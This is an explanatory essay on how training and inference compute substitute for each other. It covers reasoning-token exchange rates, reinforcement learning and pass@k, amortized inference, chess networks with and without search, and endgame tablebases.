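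Tokens also aren't the same as compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because a smaller model produces each one more cheaply. The correction depends on what the better-trained models did with their extra training compute:

| Use of ten times the training compute | Difference in parameters | Extra inference compute for the less-trained model | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data only | none | 14 times | 1.16 |
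| Parameters and data in equal proportion | 3.2 times | 4.5 times | 0.66 |
| More parameters only | 10 times | 1.4 times | 0.16 |

The middle row follows the usual rule for minimising training compute. On that assumption, inference substitutes for training about twice as well as the published figure of 1.4 implies.

The groups may differ in more than training compute. If the token totals cover one pass through GPQA's 198 questions, the better-trained group wrote about 560 tokens per question and the other group about 8,100. The shorter answers look like brief explanations, while the longer ones look like the output of models trained to reason at length. Newer training methods could therefore account for part of the apparent trade.

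Ruiloba Portilla also plotted the best scores against tokens for each half-year of model releases. Later curves were higher, but every curve flattened as the number of tokens increased. The highest score generally came at a higher token count in later periods on GPQA, on AIME (a mathematics competition) and on Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions), but not on a test of reasoning over long documents. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score.

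These plateaus compare different models, so they may partly reflect that the models using the most tokens aren't the best ones. To show that a particular model has stopped improving, someone would have to vary the number of tokens for that model alone. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with a checker, which had by far the largest span in the 2023 survey.

Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train. It uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one, so each token takes about 40 percent more compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget.

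Ruiloba Portilla used each model's low and high reasoning settings to calculate how many points it gains per tenfold increase in tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that hold conversations and use software tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder tests, with some exceptions. Because each slope is based on only two settings, it can't show where the model's scores level off.

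Extra tokens are a poor substitute for training where the larger model gains more from them. Suppose that with brief reasoning the larger model scores 30 and the smaller one 20, and that using ten times the tokens adds 10 points for the larger model and 2 for the smaller. The smaller model then needs 100,000 times as many tokens to reach 30. If the larger model also reasons ten times longer and reaches 40, the smaller one needs ten billion times as many tokens as it started with to match it. Ruiloba Portilla's policy discussion is therefore wrong to say that inference replaces training best on harder, longer tasks, since these slopes imply that it does so best on easier ones.

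### What reinforcement learning buys

Many recent models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. This training might teach the model to solve new problems, or it might help the model find on its first try an answer it would otherwise have found on its fiftieth.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning adds new ability. If it does, the trained model should stay ahead of the original, or base, model however many samples (k) each one gets. Across several model families tested on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up and passed them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark,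 a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. The model became more reliable on some problems but could no longer solve others within 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses could explain a high pass@k in mathematics, where a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In programming, where guessing rarely passes a full set of tests, the curves crossed in the same way.

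*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the lost problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 tries, it has a 92 percent chance of finding a correct answer in 256 samples. During training, however, the model might write only eight answers per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' runs, and 92 percent of the time all eight are wrong. Training then has no correct answer to reinforce, while updates from other problems can make the rare solution even rarer. The proposed remedy keeps the model close to its original behaviour on such problems and trains normally on the rest. In a test with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that the ordinary method lost.

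Yue and colleagues also tried 32 answers per problem, which helped slightly, but the base model still outperformed the trained model at large k. Making the trained model's answers more random did not close the gap either.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model when training follows a curriculum. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also holds that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that previously no amount of inference could have achieved. Its examples are tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

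These findings can be consistent, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is about 1 in 5 billion. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, the chance becomes 37 percent. Training has only made the base model's usual answer at each step more likely, but without it the model would need billions of attempts, on average, to complete the task once, far more than anyone would run. Yue and colleagues tested shorter problems, on which the base model could catch up with a few hundred samples.

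Training a model to succeed on its first try is useful even on short problems. If training raises the chance of success per try from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, one try is about as likely to succeed as at least one of 69 tries was before. The user also no longer needs a checker, because the checking took place during training.

Training can also increase what a model gains from repeated sampling. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH for use with many samples. Their method gives almost no weight to a problem the model already solves half the time, since 64 tries would almost certainly include a correct answer. Compared with ordinary training on the same examples, pass@1 fell from 15.8 to 13.5 percent and pass@64 rose from 59.8 to 67.6 percent. The drop in pass@1 is close to the margin of error, while the gain in pass@64 is well outside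 it. Developers should therefore consider how many samples a model will get in use when deciding how to train it, and results from a model trained for single answers may understate what sampling can do.

### Training that makes longer reasoning useful

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied a case simple enough to analyse exactly. A one-layer network sees examples of a linear rule, each a list of d numbers with their weighted sum, and has to work out the weights. During training, it gives an answer immediately. In use, it writes k estimates in a row, each one correcting the last. If the test question contains enough examples, the expected squared error is at most about

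d × (1 + n/(1 + H))⁻²ᵏ,

where n is the number of examples in each training question and H is the hardness of the task. H is the total variation in the data divided by the variation in its least variable direction, so it is high when the answer depends on something that the examples rarely show.

For H = 19 and n = 20, each step of reasoning cuts this bound by a factor of 4. With n = 60 the factor is 16, so half as many steps are enough. With n = 180 it is 100, and the network needs only 30 percent as many steps as at n = 20. Training on longer examples thus replaces reasoning steps, but less and less efficiently. When n is small compared with H, the trade is nearly one for one, and ten times as many examples save about nine-tenths of the steps. (This is a trade in examples and steps. It doesn't directly give an exchange rate in FLOP.)

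The same analysis explains how longer reasoning can do harm. The network sizes each correction according to the variation it saw in training. If the data vary three times as much in some direction as they did in training, each correction is three times too large. The estimate then moves past the answer and ends up twice as far from it as before. After ten steps the error is about a thousand times larger. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that training tasks should be varied, hard and relevant to the eventual use, and their experiments with the larger GPT-2 architecture supported this.

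Written reasoning in the training data can also make sampling more useful. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares two ways of teaching models to solve game puzzles after pretraining. Training on the answers alone raised pass@1 at every scale, but its benefit to pass@16 shrank for larger models. Training on worked reasoning followed by the answer gave the larger models a higher pass@16, especially on hard puzzles. At a given model size, more pretraining still led to better results after this second stage.

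A model may also stop benefiting from longer reasoning because it was never trained at that length. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only answers that finish within a fixed number of tokens. Beyond that length, models often repeat themselves. Wu and colleagues instead have the model reason for a while, write a short summary, discard the original reasoning and start again from the summary. The model can do this for many rounds without any single stretch of reasoning getting longer than those in training.

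They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way with a limit of 16,000 tokens. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 40 percent at that limit to about 70 percent with 512,000 tokens. On another mathematics test, its accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent with 256,000 tokens, and it scored higher than a 235-billion-parameter model that reasoned in the ordinary way. A plateau in a model's accuracy as it uses more tokens may therefore come from the training method, and a developer might move it without a much larger training run.

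### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

For many reasoning models, accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). On trivial questions, some reasoning models write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for almost no gain. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) estimates that this overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

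Longer reasoning can lower accuracy. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes models that start with a correct answer, change it while checking their work and then follow a longer, wrong line of reasoning. Past a certain length, the text can also become repetitive. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harmful overthinking from reasoning that is longer than necessary but leaves the answer correct. Stopping early saves compute in both cases but improves accuracy only in the first.

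Several of these studies also find that shorter answers are more often correct. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Balachandran and colleagues likewise suggest that an unusually long answer can be a sign that the model is struggling. *When More Thinking Hurts* provides a better test of whether extra reasoning causes mistakes, because it tracks how a model's answer to the same question changes as it keeps reasoning.

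If accuracy falls once answers exceed some length, extending them past that length can't replace any training. The developer can still use the compute to sample several shorter answers, provided there is a way to choose among them.

### Curves for frontier models

OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included two charts of accuracy on AIME, one for reinforcement learning compute and one for inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared their slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

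Epoch AI accepts that inference often looks like the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already do, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slopes. In one smaller study that Epoch AI cites, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling the reinforcement learning slope in Ord's comparison would make the exchange rate 1.

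The rate is also for reinforcement learning compute alone, which was a small part of total training compute for these early models. If it was 1 percent, a tenfold increase would add only 9 percent to the total and could give the same benefit as roughly tripling inference compute, even though the rate looks poor. The increase is no longer small once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the total, and Ord expects further tenfold increases to become impractical soon.

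Newer models also reach the same score with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27 percent in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year and attributes this to better training, more concise reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper hardware. Some of these changes replace inference compute with training compute, while others reduce the compute needed without adding any elsewhere. The FrontierMath figures cannot separate the two, because they omit both models' training compute.

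## Amortized inference: learning fast answers from slow ones

Longer training can replace computation at inference because the questions a system receives tend to resemble one another. In amortized inference, the system works through a sample of questions slowly, learns how the answers depend on the questions, and then answers new ones in one quick step. The name comes from accounting, where firms amortize a large cost by spreading it over the years in which they benefit. In this term, "inference" has its older statistical meaning of working out hidden causes from evidence. Amortized optimization is the more general term, which also covers other kinds of answer, such as chess moves.

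### One problem per question, or one for all of them

Let x be a question, z an answer, and J(z; x) the loss, a number that is higher for worse answers. A program that treats each question separately solves

z*(x) = the z that minimises J(z; x)

and starts again for the next x. An amortized method chooses a family of functions f(x; θ), such as a neural network with parameters θ, and solves a single larger problem:

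θ* = the θ that minimises the average of J(f(x; θ); x) over the questions x that it expects.

Once f is trained, answering a question takes one evaluation of f. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) writes the two problems in this form, and *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) covers the general method. Training on the loss J needs no solved examples, because J scores every answer. Alternatively, a developer can solve many cases first and train f to reproduce the solutions, which is called distillation.

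A shared mapping usually gives somewhat worse answers than solving each case separately. Suppose the loss is (z − x²)², so that the best answer to x is x², and the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the shared mapping f has to be a straight line, the best choice is f(x) = x − 1/6, which gives 5/6 for x = 1 instead of 1. Its average loss is 1/180, while solving each case separately would bring the loss to zero. This difference is the amortization gap, the average loss from using one shared mapping. More training can't reduce it, because this is already the best line, but a more flexible mapping can, and a parabola eliminates it.

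For x = 3 the line gives 2.83, but the right answer is 9. The amortization gap doesn't include this error, because the average covers only questions between 0 and 1. A mapping can therefore have a small gap and still fail badly on unfamiliar questions.

A program can also start from the quick answer and improve it. If each correction halves the distance to the best answer, three corrections cut the loss in this example to 1/64 of its original size. *Memory-Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (2026) calls such methods semi-amortized. Tree search with a policy network works similarly, since the network suggests moves and the search refines the choice.

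### How large the gap can be

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap in networks that represent each image with a small set of hidden variables. An encoder network estimates the likely values of those variables. In the simplest version, the estimate for each variable is a bell curve, and the encoder outputs its centre and width. Cremer and colleagues compared these outputs with the best centres and widths for each image, which they found by adjusting the values for at least a thousand steps.

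Part of the total error remains even then, because the true distribution may not be a bell curve. This part is the approximation gap, and the rest is the amortization gap. Both are measured in nats, a unit of log-probability in which one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
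| Small photographs (simplified CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap, the error from using one mapping for all inputs, made up about half of the total error for digits and 72 percent for photographs, although the photograph figures come from only 100 images. All of these images were in the training data, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the gap. In these tests, the gap grew with the difficulty of the data. A larger encoder only partly closed it, reducing it from 1.34 to 1.11 nats for digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 for clothing.

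### Reuse in statistical models and in people

People recognise a scene in a few hundred milliseconds, but working out its probable causes with standard statistical methods takes many steps. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) suggested that people and robots avoid most of this work by reusing computation from similar problems they have already solved.

One of their examples is brightness. How bright a surface looks depends on how much light falls on it and what share of that light it reflects. Computing brightness from these causes is easy, but inferring the causes from brightness is hard. A program can generate many pairs of causes, compute the brightness for each, and learn the reverse relationship from the results. Given a new brightness, it finds similar ones in its records and proposes causes like those that produced them.

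These proposals can be wrong, so Stuhlmüller and colleagues added a step that accepts or rejects each one based on how well it fits the original model. They tested the method on a network of 120 variables, 15 of them observed, after training it on ten other problems. With little training, proposals that changed up to 20 variables at once did worse than an ordinary method that changes one at a time, because the program rejected most of them. With more training, these proposals gave accurate answers sooner.

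The amortization gap appeared in a smaller test with 12 variables. A simple statistical formula learned the reverse relationship from few examples, but it could not represent the exact answer. Frequency counts learned more slowly but eventually overtook it.

In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) looked for similar reuse in people. They told 146 participants that an enemy was bribing officers in an army. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if the officer's superior has defected and 0.3 if not. Participants answered an easier question about an officer, given the behaviour of two of that officer's juniors, and a harder question about the general, given the behaviour of another officer as well. Half answered the easier question first, and half answered the harder one first.

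Someone who has answered the easier question can use the result in the harder one. Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer to the easier question into the formula for the harder one and compared the result with the person's actual answer to the harder question. The two correlated when the easier question came first (r = 0.28) but not when it came later (r = −0.11). A control question, with the same structure but no earlier answer to reuse, showed no correlation in either order. In a second experiment, which used quick choices, people answered the harder question faster than the control question only if they had already seen the easier one.

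A correlation of 0.28 is weak, but reuse would not necessarily produce a strong one. Suppose every officer whose behaviour is known has defected. The correct answers are then 84 percent for the superior and 80 percent for the general. A person who says 70 percent for the superior and reuses that figure correctly will say 76 percent for the general. The 14-point error in the first answer leads to only a 4-point error in the second, which other variation in people's answers can easily hide.

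These participants seem to have reused one stored result, as a program with a cache does. In *Memory as a Computational Resource*, Dasgupta and Gershman (2021) review evidence that people also reuse earlier computation in arithmetic, mental imagery and planning. They describe amortization in neural networks as a distributed form of such storage, in which many past results shape the same parameters. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* points out that this kind of memory, unlike a table, can supply answers for new inputs. Slower inference is still useful in vision when the input is novel or ambiguous, or when accuracy is especially important.

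### Chess without search

The searchless chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is amortized optimization on a large scale. Each question is a position and a possible move, and the answer is the chance of winning after that move. Ruoss and colleagues got the slow answers from Stockfish 16, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per question. For 15.3 billion questions, that comes to 8,864 days of computing time. They divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 bins and trained the network to predict which bin Stockfish's estimate fell into.

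Their tournament included the engine that taught the network, as well as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's methods.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | None | 2025 |
| Network with 136 million parameters | None | 2259 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | None | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 |
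| Leela's policy network | None | 2292 |
| Leela's value network | None | 2418 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 |

The largest network is rated 412 points below its teacher, so by the Elo formula it should score about 9 percent against it. Leela's policy network should score about 4 percent against the full Leela engine.

The network's strength can't come from memorised positions. Of the positions in the test games, 14.7 percent also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. The network got every move right in 95.4 percent of a separate set of 10,000 chess puzzles, where the overlap with the training data was 1.33 percent. It is also too small to store the training data. The 15.3 billion bin numbers alone would take about 13 gigabytes at 7 bits each, while the network's 270 million parameters take about 1 gigabyte at the usual four bytes each.

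Some of the remaining 412 points have little to do with amortization. The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. It also can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, because both fall into the top bin, and it may keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues handled this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network predicted at least a 99 percent chance of winning for all of them, so the network's rating depends slightly on search.

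The fixed amount of computation per move probably matters more. The network does the same amount of computation for a quiet position as for a complicated exchange, while Stockfish can follow a forcing line as far as time allows. Making the network deeper helped only up to a point. Among small models with equal numbers of parameters, those with 16 layers solved 81.3 percent of puzzles and those with 32 layers solved 79.5 percent.

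Larger networks were stronger, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the larger network's size added another 40. If every further doubling also added 40 points, matching Stockfish would take about ten more doublings, or a network of roughly 280 billion parameters. This is only an extrapolation, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether scale alone would close the gap.

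Training also minimises the average error, but a single mistake can lose a game. A chess master who looked at the network's games noticed occasional tactical mistakes. A player that blunders on one move in 50 has a 45 percent chance of getting through a 40-move game without a blunder.

### Later chess networks

Later searchless networks are better for their size. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network distilled from Leela, with an attention mechanism adapted to the geometry of the board. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of this design beat their networks of comparable size with less computation. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that a Leela network called BT4, which matches the Chessformer network in every published dimension, solves 93.5 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Leela's older policy network solved 88.6 percent of the 10,000 puzzles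 in Ruoss and colleagues' test. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, using one pass per move, won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

These results don't show how much of the 412-point gap remains, because the new networks were not rated alongside the same Stockfish settings. Better networks also strengthen engines that search. According to *Chessformer*, versions of Leela that combine the new network with search have won elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. A network can therefore improve a great deal and still be far behind an engine that uses it to search.

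Copying a search engine may also be the wrong aim for a network that will play without search. A sacrifice that is best for a player that will search again on every later turn can be a bad move for one that can't. *Beyond Search-Imitation* treats the moves that Leela's search explored as a noisy target for such a network and trains BT4 further to go beyond imitation.

### Search that teaches its own network

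Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on a fixed engine, and they think this method is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the engine. AlphaZero avoids a fixed teacher, because its search uses the same network that it trains. This is expert iteration, in which the search plays the part of an expert and the network that of an apprentice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the loop for Leela:

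1. The engine plays a game against itself, choosing each move by tree search with the current network as its guide.
2. Training adjusts the policy toward the share of visits each move received, and the value estimate toward the result of the game.
3. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

For example, the network might give 60 percent to move A, 30 percent to B and 10 percent to C. After 400 simulations, the search has visited A 100 times, B 280 times and C 20 times, because B turned out better a few moves later. The new targets are 25, 70 and 5 percent. After training, the network is more likely to favour B immediately, and the next search can use its simulations to examine the moves after B. Training also changes the network's choices in similar positions that the search never examined.

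The loop moves a lot of inference into training. If each simulation takes one pass through a network with N parameters, 400 simulations take about 800N operations, while training once on the resulting example takes about 6N. Most of the compute then goes into producing examples, even if training uses each one several times.

The network learns only part of what search adds. After 40 days of training on search results, AlphaGo Zero's network was still 2,130 Elo points weaker alone than with search. This training can improve play both with and without search and still leave a gap between them. It stops helping when search no longer finds better moves than the network would choose, or when the network can't represent the improvements.

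Shrinking a finished network causes a further loss, and making up for it with search may take a lot of compute. Braun distilled the chess network described earlier into a much smaller one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2873 points, below the 2925 that the original reached with 1,000.

A network can learn from the results of searches that an earlier version performed. For example, Leela's developers trained a network called T82 on search records from an earlier model.

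### Search outside and inside a language model

A model can also learn to carry out the search itself. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model entirely on text records of board games. Given a position and a move, the model writes the new position, lists legal moves with their estimated chances of winning, and names the best one. For chess, the estimates in its training data came from Stockfish.

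Without search, the model scored 2923 points in Schultz and colleagues' tournament, about the same as the 2926 scored by Ruoss and colleagues' network. The model had ten times as many parameters, but it also covered four games and evaluated every move in one response, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

In external search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for each new position. The model supplies the legal moves and their values, and it can also work out the next position, so the program doesn't need a separate implementation of the rules. If a response has an invalid format, the program gives that branch the worst possible value and avoids it. The chess ratings rose steadily with the number of simulations:

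| Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Schultz and colleagues anchored these estimates to ratings from fast games, which their searching model would be too slow to play. The differences between rows are therefore more meaningful than the absolute levels.

In internal search, the model writes out the search tree in a single response. Schultz and colleagues used Stockfish to build small trees, turned them into text, and trained the model further on a mixture in which these trees made up 40 percent of the data. The prompt sets the tree's breadth (how many moves to consider at each position) and its depth. The model then examines the moves, evaluates the positions they lead to, and carries the results back to the starting position. On 5,980 test positions, it produced a tree of the requested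 shape 99.6 percent of the time.

In one position, the model's first estimates favoured a move to d6. After exploring its top three candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Larger trees generally led to stronger play, but the largest tested, with a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, contained at most 20 positions beyond the starting one. The external program used up to 2,000 simulations.

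Internal search amortizes the method of searching. The model has learned how to expand and compare lines, but it still has to generate tokens for every position it considers, so most of the computation remains. Developers can go further and train a model to give the final answer without writing out the search tree, which is one way to absorb reasoning into its weights.

### Direct and amortized optimization

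The AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes between direct and amortized optimizers in AI. A direct optimizer searches for the best action when a situation arises, as a chess program does with tree search. An amortized optimizer applies a mapping it learned from earlier situations and their solutions. Many systems combine the two, and Millidge expects advanced AI to do so as well, because amortization saves so much computation.

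Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers respond differently to more compute. With unlimited compute, a direct optimizer finds the action that scores highest on its objective, even if nobody has seen such an action before. An amortized optimizer given more compute models the solutions in its training data more accurately. It should therefore stay closer to its earlier behaviour, and its main risk is that it generalises wrongly to unfamiliar cases. Safety thus depends mostly on the objective for a direct optimizer and heavily on the training data for an amortized one.

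Staying close to the training data is reassuring only if someone knows what that data contains, which may be difficult when a developer uses extra compute to generate more of it. AlphaZero's training loop does this, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human without a single human game. Data produced by search can contain the same surprising solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and a network trained on that data can learn to repeat them. Checking the data for unwanted solutions may then be as hard as checking the search.

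Some difference remains because real datasets are finite. A network has to extrapolate to positions that the search never reached, while a program that searches during play can examine those positions when they arise.

Schultz and colleagues' results allow a rough test of Millidge's claim using Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Their model had trained on Chess960, while the network from Ruoss and colleagues had trained only on ordinary chess. In ordinary chess, the Ruoss network was 145 points above a weakened version of Stockfish and 150 below a stronger version. In Chess960, it was 67 above and 228 below, a loss of 78 points against each. The Schultz model's advantage over the weaker Stockfish hardly changed, from 142 points to 137. Unfamiliar starting positions made the amortized player noticeably weaker, although it still played well. The test is mild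 because Chess960 games come to resemble ordinary ones after the opening.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Another objection to Millidge's distinction is that a network may learn to search internally, so that what looks from outside like a quick, amortized answer comes from comparing possible futures. Millidge agrees this could happen but thinks powerful internal search is difficult in current networks, because each pass has a fixed number of steps and no loops. Critics reply that nobody knows which computations such networks can learn, and that language models get a kind of loop by reading their own output.

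*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of T82, which has 109 million parameters and plays at a Lichess rating of over 2600 with one pass per move. The network keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the values for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this changed the network's choice of move.

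The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing the network's values for that square in a middle layer could reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most important unrelated square had a smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent. A simple program could also identify the player's second move from the network's internal values with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent using values from an untrained copy.

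This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. It comes from about 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected from 900,000 because the network solved them and a weaker one did not, so it doesn't show how often look-ahead matters in ordinary play. They also examined only one line of play at a time, whereas search compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. So even in a network without loops, the boundary between direct and amortized optimization is less clear than in the definitions.

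However, internal look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the same network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer gave the correct move but running the full network did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these cases. About 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When the researchers changed the network's internal values to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

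They also ran Leela's training search on these positions, and on average 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move. Training would therefore have taught the network the right answer if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. A preference for safe moves, useful in most games, carried over to positions where it was wrong. This fits Millidge's view that misgeneralization is the main weakness of amortized systems, even though the network was also looking ahead. Leela finds the forgotten moves with enough search during play, but it would need less search if it took its policy from the second-to-last layer.

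## Lookup tables and the limits of storing answers

A lookup table avoids the mistakes of a chess network by storing every answer exactly. However, the storage and the work of filling the table grow with the number of possible questions, including those nobody will ask.

### Chess endgames

Builders of endgame tables work backward from checkmate, a method called retrograde analysis. For endings with more pieces, they have to build the tables in a particular order. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables come first. A promotion replaces a pawn with another piece, so tables without pawns come before tables with one pawn, and so on. Lichess' *Op1* gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, which depends through promotions on 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that number to 8, but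 some entries would be wrong because a pawn occasionally has to become a lesser piece.

Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* counts the positions for each number of pieces, treating mirror images and swapped colours as the same position.

| Pieces, including kings | Unique legal positions | Growth over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | |
| 4 | 125 million | 340 times |
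| 5 | 25.9 billion | 207 times |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 146 times |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112 times |
| 8 | 38.2 quadrillion | 90 times |

The tables are complete up to seven pieces. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on Lichess, the seven-piece set took five months to generate, partly on a machine with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The set takes up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. In one seven-piece position, White needs 1,034 half-moves to force a winning capture. No program could realistically search that far ahead, but a program with the table finds each move by reading a few entries.

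Nobody has a complete eight-piece set. Lichess offers a partial one of about 63 terabytes, covering positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, so the builders could skip most of the promotion chain. These positions are 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in games. A partial table can therefore be much more useful than its size suggests if its builders know which entries people are likely to look up.

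In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, the programmer Ronald de Man, writing as syzygy, released software in 2026 that can in principle build the full set on ordinary hardware with enough disk space. By the end of May, de Man had made two of the 2,520 tables. One of them, four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes. Its identical pieces make it about 50 times smaller than the largest tables without pawns, which de Man expects to take nearly two weeks each. The largest tables with one pawn might take a month. The complete set would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes (1,500 to 2,000 terabytes), and de Man doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030. De Man thinks storing and distributing the files is a bigger problem than computing them. Another hobbyist there has since offered to host two to three petabytes.

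### A table for all of chess

*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) bases its estimate on a random sample of two million candidate positions, each checked for legality. At 0.35 bits per position, a table of all legal positions would take about 2 × 10⁴³ bytes. The 24-terabyte hard drives needed to store it, at 0.7 kilograms each, would weigh about 100,000 times as much as the Earth.

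Denser storage would reduce the weight, but someone would still have to compute the entries. A computer that solved 10¹⁸ positions per second would take 1.5 × 10¹⁹ years, about a billion times the age of the universe.

Leaving out unusual positions doesn't help enough. Gourion showed that fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ arrangements of the pieces can arise without a promotion. If the true number is close to that limit, the same computer would still need over a trillion years, and the drives would weigh roughly as much as the Moon. The table would also be useless in the many endgames that depend on promoting a pawn.

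### Checkers: store the endings and search the rest

A program can play perfectly from the start of a game if it has one good move for every position it could face while following its own strategy, whatever the opponent does. It doesn't need the value of every possible position. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) used this to prove that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In the paper's terms, checkers is "weakly solved" because the result and a strategy are known from the starting position. A game is "strongly solved" only when the result of every position is known.

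"Checkers Is Solved" combined backward analysis with forward search. The backward analysis found the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and these results were compressed into 237 gigabytes. The forward search then worked from the opening toward those positions. Because checkers players must capture when they can, pieces disappear quickly and many lines soon reach a stored position.

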